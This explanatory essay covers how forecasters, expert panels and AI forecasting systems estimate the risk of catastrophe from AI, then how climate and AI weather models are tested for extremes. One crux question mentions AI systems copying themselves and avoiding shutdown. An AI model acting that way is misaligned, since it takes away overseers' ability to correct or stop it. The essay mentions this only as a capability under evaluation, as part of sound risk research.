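A measure of research output would help forecasters predict when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, but they would still have to rely on judgement to estimate the probability that such a system causes a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute made the most elaborate attempt to collect such judgements in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts.

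Participants worked through four stages of forecasting and debate, with incentives for accuracy and for writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Questions about outcomes as late as 2100 can't be resolved in time to reward accurate forecasts, so for long-range questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that this worked on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. They doubt that it works for extinction, because it depends on more effort bringing people closer to the truth. If effort doesn't help, participants may score best by guessing the conventional answer.

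The table gives the median probabilities of human extinction by 2100 that titotal quotes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The public figures come from a separate survey of 912 college graduates.

| Group | Extinction from any cause | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public | 5% | 2% |

The experts disagreed with one another even more than with the superforecasters. The two groups' median estimates for extinction caused by AI differed by a factor of eight, but the middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. Three-quarters of the superforecasters answered 1% or less. The two groups also differed widely on AI catastrophes short of extinction.

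Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when there was little risk that the outcome would embarrass them. Its evidence is that those most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The first pattern is weak evidence of bias, since anyone who sincerely expects the danger to come from much more capable AI systems would forecast the same way. Misjudging the other participants is harder to explain as a considered view about AI.

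### Where sceptics and worried experts part ways

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller and more intensive format. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were worried about AI, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31. Over eight weeks the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not the reason they had changed their forecasts.

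Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But one reader of the results noticed that the sceptics left out the claim the worried group put first in its own summary, which was that survival requires many things to go right.

The omission matters because the two framings give very different numbers. A catastrophe that requires six independent steps, each with an even chance, has a probability of 1.6%. If survival instead requires six independent things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 47%. Both calculations also depend on the steps being independent. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50% chance at each of six remaining stages, and so a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. As titotal points out, the most likely mistake was ignoring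 the correlation between stages, since a candidate who survives the early ones is more likely to survive the rest.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the institute expected one of the top cruxes to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 points. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities, which dominate public discussion, did not seem to be strong cruxes.

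Measuring disagreement in percentage points can hide a large change of mind. Suppose a worried expert would go from 20% to 26% if evaluators found the dangerous capabilities, and a sceptic would go from 0.12% to 0.6%. The gap between them would widen from 19.9 to 25.4 percentage points, even though the sceptic's estimate would rise fivefold. The ratio of their estimates would fall from 167 to 43. The best cruxes therefore seem to have a small effect partly because the disagreement is measured in percentage points.

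The groups disagreed mostly about what happens after 2030. Both expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI and the worried group gave 40%. Severe harm included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, so these figures don't mean the groups agreed this closely about extinction.

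The two groups' dates reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived. The worried group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to argue this way. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is weak. The strength of that sign depends on how well those people have forecast AI in particular.

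### Thirty-eight questions with answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

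Both groups underestimated AI progress. The next table shows the probability they gave to the results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
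| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four probably reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. Treated as a single result, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1. Weighting the two medians for AI extinction equally gives an average of 1.7%. Updating the weights raises this to 2.3% with the 3 to 1 ratio and 3.0% with the 65 to 1 ratio, so even a reading generous to the experts less than doubles the average.

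The experts also probably don't have better judgement in general, because they did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change in both fields, which made them more accurate only on AI.

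Individual participants beat the public but not two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits such algorithms. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that the median beat trend extrapolation.

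The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found correlations close to zero between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk, none significant. This rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If skill accounted for only a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.1, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 169 people.

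The result weakens a common reason for siding with the sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that if any of the tournament's estimates deserved weight, the superforecasters' did, because earlier research had found that domain experts forecast less well. On these questions, the experts did as well as the superforecasters overall and better on AI. But accuracy about benchmarks, such as whether AI systems will win mathematics medals, does not show that a person can predict whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

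### Risk under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked panelists how likely AI was to cause the death of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

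| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the experts' median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. In the slow scenario, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, other causes again account for about 5%. This check is rough because medians don't have to add up, but it suggests that the experts' estimates of other risks changed little between the scenarios.

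Forecasters thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%, so the superforecasters' scepticism about extinction doesn't extend to every kind of harm. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

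A reader who wants one overall probability of catastrophe needs to know how likely rapid progress is. The survey for LEAP's first report asked what percentage of panel members would say at the end of 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched events. The report presented the answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, which is a different quantity.

The same answer can come from very different beliefs. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. A second expert sees a 20% chance of unmistakably rapid progress, in which case 95% of the panel would call it rapid, and expects 5% to do so otherwise. The second expert's average forecast is also 23% (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5%). But the first expert sees almost no chance that the panel will settle on "rapid", while the second sees a 20% chance. If the second expert reports the most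 likely share instead of the average, the answer drops to 5% with no change in belief.

Readers raised the problem in November 2025, and by December 2 the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. In a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader notes that the institute also updated that post, and credits titotal with fully explaining the error. The survey data had not changed, but anyone who had used the 23% to combine the two risk estimates needed a new calculation.

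The format of a question can matter even more than its interpretation. The institute asked members of the public for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 and got a median of 2%. In a follow-up, it gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

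titotal attributes the fall to anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay near whatever number a person has just seen, and notes that both formats may be to blame. The lightning example suggests tiny numbers, while people rarely use percentages below 1% in everyday life. This experiment doesn't show that experts are equally suggestible. It does show that a median from a large sample can look precise when most respondents had no settled belief to report.

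### What counts as a catastrophe

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds, in this case three. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 18 of the 24 had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if organisations added no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, five still exceeded 10% and all 24 exceeded 5%. The highest figures without new safeguards were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, according to Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?*

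These numbers are far higher than LEAP's 0.08% to 1% for 2030, largely because the MIT study defined "catastrophe" much more broadly. Its definition covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible civilisation-scale harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms. A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion would qualify even if it killed nobody. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless summed up the highest figures as a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions".

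LEAP's question about smaller disasters is a closer comparison, since it also used a threshold of $100 billion. Its experts gave at most a one in four chance of such an event by 2031 from any AI-related cause. The MIT panel gave almost that much to a single category. Part of the difference may be because the MIT panel included intangible harms and used means, whereas LEAP used medians. If nine experts say 5% and one says 85%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13%.

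GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against adding up the figures for the 18 risks. If each risk had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%, but the risks can overlap. One cyberattack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition. In the same release, Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, says that nuclear power or aviation would treat risks this high as intolerable. His comparison fairly conveys how worried the experts are, but nobody has yet checked the MIT panel's estimates, while aviation can check its own against millions of flights.

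### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now produce such forecasts far faster and more cheaply than a panel. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark of questions about future events. On September 5, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

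A direct contest earlier in the year was almost as close. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reported that the professionals led as a team by 1.25 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The professionals therefore gave the right answers only about 1.3% more probability than the bots did, which could easily be chance. A year earlier, their lead was 20 points, or about 22% more probability. Individually, however, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

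The benchmark result is less secure. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps AI systems. It also quotes a forecaster's objection that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck.

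Some ForecastBench questions also come with the current price from a prediction market, so a system could do well by repeating it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 human and AI entries had demonstrably beaten that price. The superforecasters' median and the leading AI system came closest. Similar scores for superforecasters and AI on these questions may show little more than that both stayed near the market price, and no market offers a reliable price on human extinction for forecasters to follow.

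It is hard to measure AI forecasters' skill with backtests, because an AI system may have read about the events it is supposed to predict. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason to doubt earlier claims of parity. It cites an experiment in which AI systems told to pretend they didn't know an outcome scored very differently from systems that didn't know it. Contests on live questions avoid this problem but can only cover short periods.

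The Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO) uses AI forecasters to estimate the risk of catastrophe. The columnist Tim Harford reported in September 2026 that they put the chance that AI kills a tenth of the world's population at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. These estimates are compatible with LEAP's ranges for the same years, but the agreement is weak confirmation because AI systems that search the web can read what human panels have said. AIRO also forecasts smaller losses, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Those forecasts can be checked sooner and could reveal bad calibration, although accuracy on small accidents may be a poor guide to accuracy on large ones.

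Both AI forecasters and the best human forecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems that year. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November, one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI.

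One such miss should shift opinion, though not settle it. Suppose someone starts with a 20% suspicion that these forecasters systematically underrate AI, giving 5% to events that have a 30% chance. The event they missed is six times as likely if the suspicion is right, so the suspicion rises to 60%. Forecasters were also too low on all four of the tournament's AI questions. Those questions came from a list fixed in 2022, so that record doesn't depend on people's tendency to remember misses.

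Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations for the misses. The first is that they were a single piece of bad luck, because a general surge in AI affects every benchmark at once. If so, forecasts should do better from now on. The second is that forecasters usually start from past frequencies and adjust slightly, which works for most subjects but may fail for a technology that keeps breaking its own records. The Riemann proof favours the second explanation. By the summer of 2026 forecasters had seen several years of surprises and could have adjusted for them, so the new miss is harder to dismiss as part of the same bad luck.

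Underestimating progress also lowers estimates of risk. If only LEAP's two scenarios were possible, a forecaster who gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3.6%, and one who gave it a 60% chance would put it at 6.8%. AI forecasters have also been weaker at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, so giving them the correct scenario may not correct their answers.

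### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of current estimates of existential risk from AI. They think a government owes people a justification for such restrictions, and that a number that comes from intuition can't provide one. When they reissued their essay in October 2026, they wrote that the estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

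They see only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to derive the probability from a reliable theory. Physics, combined with records of thousands of small asteroid impacts, gives a usable estimate of the chance of a large one, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems and governments will behave. The third is personal judgement, which others might accept if the forecaster had a good record.

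Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't realistically reveal that a forecaster overestimates the probability of rare events. They consider two forecasters predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never forecasts below 1%. They calculate that showing which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million questions with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

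Those figures come from an unhelpful design in which the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. If they answered only questions with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A forecaster who gave 1% to each of 300 independent disasters, none of which happened, would already look suspect by the rule of three. Exaggeration is therefore detectable in principle. The main obstacle is that skill at forecasting hundreds of observable rare events might not carry over to extinction by AI, a point Narayanan and Kapoor raise separately.

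Their claim that the estimates are probably inflated is weaker. They reasonably point out that people who fear AI are more likely to join the communities that make these forecasts, and that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to forecasters who assign zero probability to something that happens. But they leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, on the grounds that those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. Who must justify a policy has no bearing on whether the true risk is above or below the estimates. They also regard forecasts of AI milestones as a better use of forecasters' skill, and when those forecasts have been wrong, they have mostly been too low.

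Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger argument about how officials use the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% probability of doom as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower. Quoting a probability without its reasoning communicates very little if one person can see it as optimistic and another as an emergency.

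Molly Hickman, who had worked on the tournament's data and then joined Metaculus, replied that words are worse than numbers because people attach very different probabilities to phrases such as "very unlikely". A policymaker who refuses to give a number still acts on some view of the risk. She also argued that forecasts are useful for unusual events. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecast rose to 45% by January 28 and 70% by February 11, while some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24.

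The Ukraine example shows that some unusual events can be forecast, but it doesn't show that extinction can be. Forecasters could watch troops gather in that case, and they learned within weeks whether they were right. Hickman's suggestion that AI forecasters build up a public record is sensible, but the tournament's accuracy check found no sign that a good short-range record indicates whose long-range view is right.

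Her best argument is that numbers make reasoning easier to inspect, and one of her examples unintentionally shows this. She imagines someone who estimates the existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. After such an attack, this person would raise the risk to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's stated total, so at least one of the three numbers has to change. If this person had said only that the risk was negligible but that a major attack would be worrying, nobody could have found the inconsistency.

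Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice has a similar problem. They recommend measures that help across a wide range of risk estimates, which is sensible when the estimates are this poor. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As one of their readers objected, that is itself a forecast about existential risk, and it needs the same kind of support that they find missing in other forecasts.

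## How climate and weather models are checked for extremes

Climate scientists have spent decades on a problem much like the one facing AI forecasters. They have to describe a world warmer than any that people have measured, and governments have to make decisions before it arrives. But climate scientists have more to work with than AI forecasters do. Research groups have built dozens of climate models, largely from established physics, and can compare them with long records from satellites and weather stations. They also release a new generation of models every few years, so researchers can test a method that worked on one generation on the next.

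*Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) contrasts climate forecasting with hurricane forecasting. Hurricane forecasters compare their predictions with storm after storm and keep the modelling choices that work, whereas climate forecasters get only one future and have to predict it in advance.

A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and solves the equations of motion and heat for each cell. Clouds are often smaller than a cell, so modellers represent them with approximate rules, and experts can reasonably choose different ones. This is the main reason that models produce different estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. Modelling groups run the same experiments in a series of Coupled Model Intercomparison Projects. The models in the sixth project are more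 detailed than those in the fifth, but their estimates of climate sensitivity vary more. *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (Schlund, Lauer and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of 2.1 to 4.7 °C for the fifth project and 1.8 to 5.6 °C for the sixth.

### Why the models are not a random sample

*A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* (Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues, 2017) points out that weighting models equally and treating the spread of their results as a probability distribution assumes that the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible and scattered around the truth, and that their range matches the real uncertainty.

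None of these assumptions holds. Groups borrow one another's code, and some models simulate almost no September Arctic sea ice even for today's climate. All the models share some limitations, so their average can be biased. Their range would be too wide if it included a very unrealistic model, and too narrow if every model lacked the same process. Knutti and colleagues say that nobody knows which error is larger, and that this may vary by region and variable.

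Collections of climate models that contain whatever research groups happen to submit are commonly called "ensembles of opportunity", a term used in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* (Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2020). Adding ten lightly edited copies of an existing model to such a collection would make its average look more precise without adding any knowledge about the climate.

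### Emergent constraints

Climate scientists can't check a model's forecast for 2100, but they can sometimes find a quantity they can measure today that predicts which models will forecast high or low values. They call this relationship an emergent constraint because it appears only when they compare many models.

The method begins with two numbers from each model: *x*, a quantity that people can observe now, and *y*, the future change they want to know. The analyst fits a straight line across the models:

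$$\hat y=a+bx$$

The analyst then measures *x* in the real world and reads the corresponding *y* off the line. If *M* models lie around the line with a residual standard deviation of *s*, the variance of the prediction is

$$\sigma^2=s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{M}+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_m (x_m-\bar x)^2}\right)$$

Here *x̄* is the average of the models' values. Uncertainty in the measurement of *x* widens the result further.

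The constraint is more useful when the models lie closer to the line. If *x* explains 92% of the variance in *y* (r² = 0.92), the scatter around the line is only 28% of the original spread. If *x* explains 30%, the scatter is still 84%, so the constraint is of little use.

The last term of the formula penalizes extrapolation surprisingly little. With 17 models, the prediction error for an observation three standard deviations from their average is only about 24% larger than for an observation at the average. The formula is valid only if the line stays straight outside the models' range, where the analyst cannot check it. Williamson and colleagues therefore recommend that the observed value fall well within that range.

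### Snow as a rehearsal for climate change

The best-established constraint concerns snow. Snow reflects sunlight, so when warming melts it, the darker ground absorbs more heat and causes further warming. Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, measured this feedback in 17 models as the drop in the reflectivity of northern land per degree of warming between the twentieth and twenty-second centuries. The results differed by a factor of three.

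The same melting happens every spring. Hall and Qu divided the fall in reflectivity from April to May by the rise in temperature over the same period. Across the 17 models, this seasonal figure predicted the long-term one with an r² of 0.92 and a slope of nearly one. So a model's figure for an ordinary spring was almost the same as its figure for two centuries of warming, apparently because snow responds quickly to warmth.

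The observed seasonal value came from nearly twenty years of satellite data. Three models were very close to the observed range, eleven had too weak a feedback, and three had a feedback that was too strong by at most 20%. The satellite estimate could be wrong, but the models with the weakest feedback could be right only if it overstated the spring fall in reflectivity by a factor of two.

*Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6* (Thackeray, Hall and colleagues, 2022) tested the relationships on the sixth generation of models. The snow relationship was as strong as in earlier generations, and a similar relationship for sea ice was slightly weaker. The constraint was therefore a reliable way to identify poor models. Hall and Qu had hoped that modellers could easily correct such errors, but a few models still simulated snow and ice badly, so the seasonal feedback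 varied about as much between models as it had in the fifth generation.

### Constraints that faded

Constraints on climate sensitivity itself have done much worse. Schlund and colleagues applied eleven published constraints, nearly all developed on the fifth generation of climate models or earlier, to the sixth generation. The table shows how much of the variation in climate sensitivity each of five constraints explained.

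| Present-day quantity | r², fifth generation | r², sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Year-to-year variation in global temperature | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Error in rainfall over the south-eastern Pacific | 0.33 | Below 0.01 |
| Mixing in the lower atmosphere | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Response of tropical clouds' reflectivity to sea temperature | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Seasonal response of low ocean clouds | 0.05 | 0.62 |

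Eight of the eleven relationships were statistically significant in the fifth generation of models, and five were in the sixth. Five is still far more than expected by chance, but the 66% ranges for climate sensitivity became 51% wider on average, the best estimates rose by 12%, and one relationship changed direction.

The constraint in the last row of the table had an r² of 0.38 on the fifth-generation models used in the original study. Adding eleven more models from the same generation cut its r² to 0.05, yet it did better than any other constraint on the sixth generation. With so few models, a constraint can seem to succeed or fail depending on which models are available.

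Some of the weaker constraints were probably coincidences. Climate models produce a huge number of variables, and some will correlate by chance. Williamson and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary models that each output 100 random numbers. These can be paired in 4,950 ways, so about 250 pairs will pass the usual 5% test for correlation. Other constraints may have depended on simplifications in the older models. If one kind of cloud accounts for most of the disagreement between models, anything connected with that cloud will predict climate sensitivity. Sixth-generation models represent clouds differently, especially over the Southern Ocean, and the old relationships weakened.

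This happened even though the original studies had offered a plausible mechanism for every constraint. Schlund and colleagues describe earlier work by Caldwell and colleagues, who checked whether the proposed mechanisms could explain the relationships. They judged four of 19 constraints credible and found the rest either implausible or impossible to test in this way. The snow constraint is simpler because it connects one process to the same process on a longer timescale, while climate sensitivity is the combined result of many processes. Schlund and colleagues conclude that a constraint on climate sensitivity is better understood as a constraint on the particular process it measures.

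Even a strong relationship can mislead if all the models have the same fault. Williamson and colleagues give the example of rain that evaporates from leaves before reaching the soil. Many models simulate too little of this evaporation, and their developers may have compensated by making plants release too much water from the soil. The total then looks right, but an analyst who uses real measurements of water released by plants as *x* will get a biased *y*. The regression cannot detect this because it assumes the real climate is one more point near the line. *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?* (2019) discusses the method's strong statistical assumptions and the concern that it understates uncertainty.

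### Weighting models by skill and independence

A different approach keeps all the models but gives them unequal votes. Knutti and colleagues give model *i* a weight proportional to

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}$$

*D* measures how far the model is from observations, and *S* measures how far two models are from each other. The constants *σ_D* and *σ_S* determine what counts as far. The numerator is smaller for models that fit the observations badly. The denominator is close to 1 for a model unlike any other and close to 2 for a model with one near copy, so the model and its copy together count about as much as one model.

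In an example with three models, A and B are near copies that predict 5 °C of warming, and C is unrelated and predicts 3 °C. A and B are 0.1*σ_S* apart, and C is 3*σ_S* from both. A and B are each *σ_D* from the observations, and C is 0.5*σ_D* from them.

| | Equal votes | Independence only | Skill and independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of A | 33% | 25% | 16% |
| Weight of B | 33% | 25% | 16% |
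| Weight of C | 33% | 50% | 68% |
| Average warming | 4.3 °C | 4.0 °C | 3.6 °C |

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of *σ_D*. If the analyst halves it, C's weight rises to 95%.

Brunner and colleagues set this constant with a perfect-model test. They treat one model as the real climate, weight the others by how well they match its past, and check the weighted forecast against its simulated future. They repeat this with other models in that role and choose the strongest weighting for which the 80% range still contains the right answer 80% of the time. In a further test with 27 older models as stand-ins for the real climate, weighting improved the forecasts by about 17% on average.

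When applied to the real climate, the method lowered projected end-of-century warming under very high emissions from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C, relative to 1995–2014, but narrowed the likely range by only 13%. Brunner and colleagues could have made the weighting sharper by relying on each model's recent warming trend, the best single predictor of future warming. But the trend varied as much between repeated runs of one model as between models, so they combined it with four steadier measures. This left a wider range but reduced the risk of giving a model more weight because its trend matched observations by chance.

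The perfect-model test can't detect an error that every model shares, because the model standing in for reality has it too. The weighting can also unfairly penalise two independent models as copies when they resemble each other because both are close to the truth. Knutti and colleagues found that this mattered little in their example, where real copies were much closer to each other than to the observations.

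### The hot models

The sixth generation of climate models made it hard to defend giving every model equal weight. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) reports that 27% of them had a higher climate sensitivity than any model in the previous generation. Evidence from outside the models suggested a lower sensitivity. Many of the hottest models reproduced historical temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age also had trouble. A review that combined historical records, ancient climates and studies of individual processes put climate sensitivity between 2.6 and 4.1 °C with 66% probability.

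The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) therefore stopped using the plain average of the models for its main temperature projections. It combined three studies that weighted models by their fit to past temperatures with a simpler model tuned to the narrower range of sensitivity. The resulting projections had 0.2 to 0.7 °C less warming by 2100 than the plain average.

But the IPCC published only global results in this form. Researchers studying droughts or heatwaves in one region still had to use the individual models, and many kept averaging all of them. The Carbon Brief article, whose authors also wrote a comment in *Nature* on the problem, suggests a simpler method, which is to drop every model that warms by less than 1.4 °C or more than 2.2 °C by the time carbon dioxide doubles. This removes about 40% of the models, and the rest closely reproduce the IPCC's global projections.

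The paper recommends using the hot models to study what would happen if climate sensitivity were above 5 °C, and puts the chance of that at a little over 5%. About 18% of the models are above 5 °C, roughly three times that probability, so the share of hot models is a poor guide to how likely such a high sensitivity is.

Another option is to ask what happens at 2 °C of warming, whenever each model reaches it. Models that warm too fast can then contribute to forecasts of local effects without distorting the forecast of when the world reaches 2 °C. Forecasters still have to estimate that date separately, and some effects depend on how fast the warming happens.

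### Storms missing from the training data

Weather forecasting allows a more direct test of extremes, because researchers can leave the worst events out of a model's training data and then check whether it predicts them. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to FourCastNet, a neural network trained on past weather to predict conditions six hours ahead. FourCastNet makes longer forecasts by repeating that step.

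They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For another, they removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly meant removing all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the scale. This removed a quarter of the data, so they also trained a control version on data that kept the strong storms but had the same amount removed at random. They trained every version five times from different starting points and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

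The version trained without strong storms could not predict them. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Nearly all the forecasts from the full and control versions reached Category 5, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly to about Category 3. This version also predicted weakening when Sun and colleagues started the forecasts after a storm was already stronger than any in the training data. A few of its forecasts reached Category 5 pressures, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

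The usual scores did not show this, because all three versions were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker tropical storms and the paths of the strong ones. The five differently trained copies would not have helped either, because their forecasts of Lee were all wrong in the same direction.

Strong storms of the right kind in other regions did help. Sun and colleagues trained two more versions of the model, one without strong storms in the western Pacific and one without them in the North Atlantic. Both predicted that storms would intensify in the region whose strong storms had been removed, and many of the forecasts reached Category 5. They were usually less accurate than the full version's forecasts, but for three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong storms there did about as well.

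Storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressure can be just as low and they were common in the training data. They get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm. Littlewood and Strigini had found no measure of similarity that would let engineers use confidence in one system to justify confidence in another. This experiment doesn't provide one, but it shows that a shared mechanism can matter more than a similar value on an obvious measure such as pressure.

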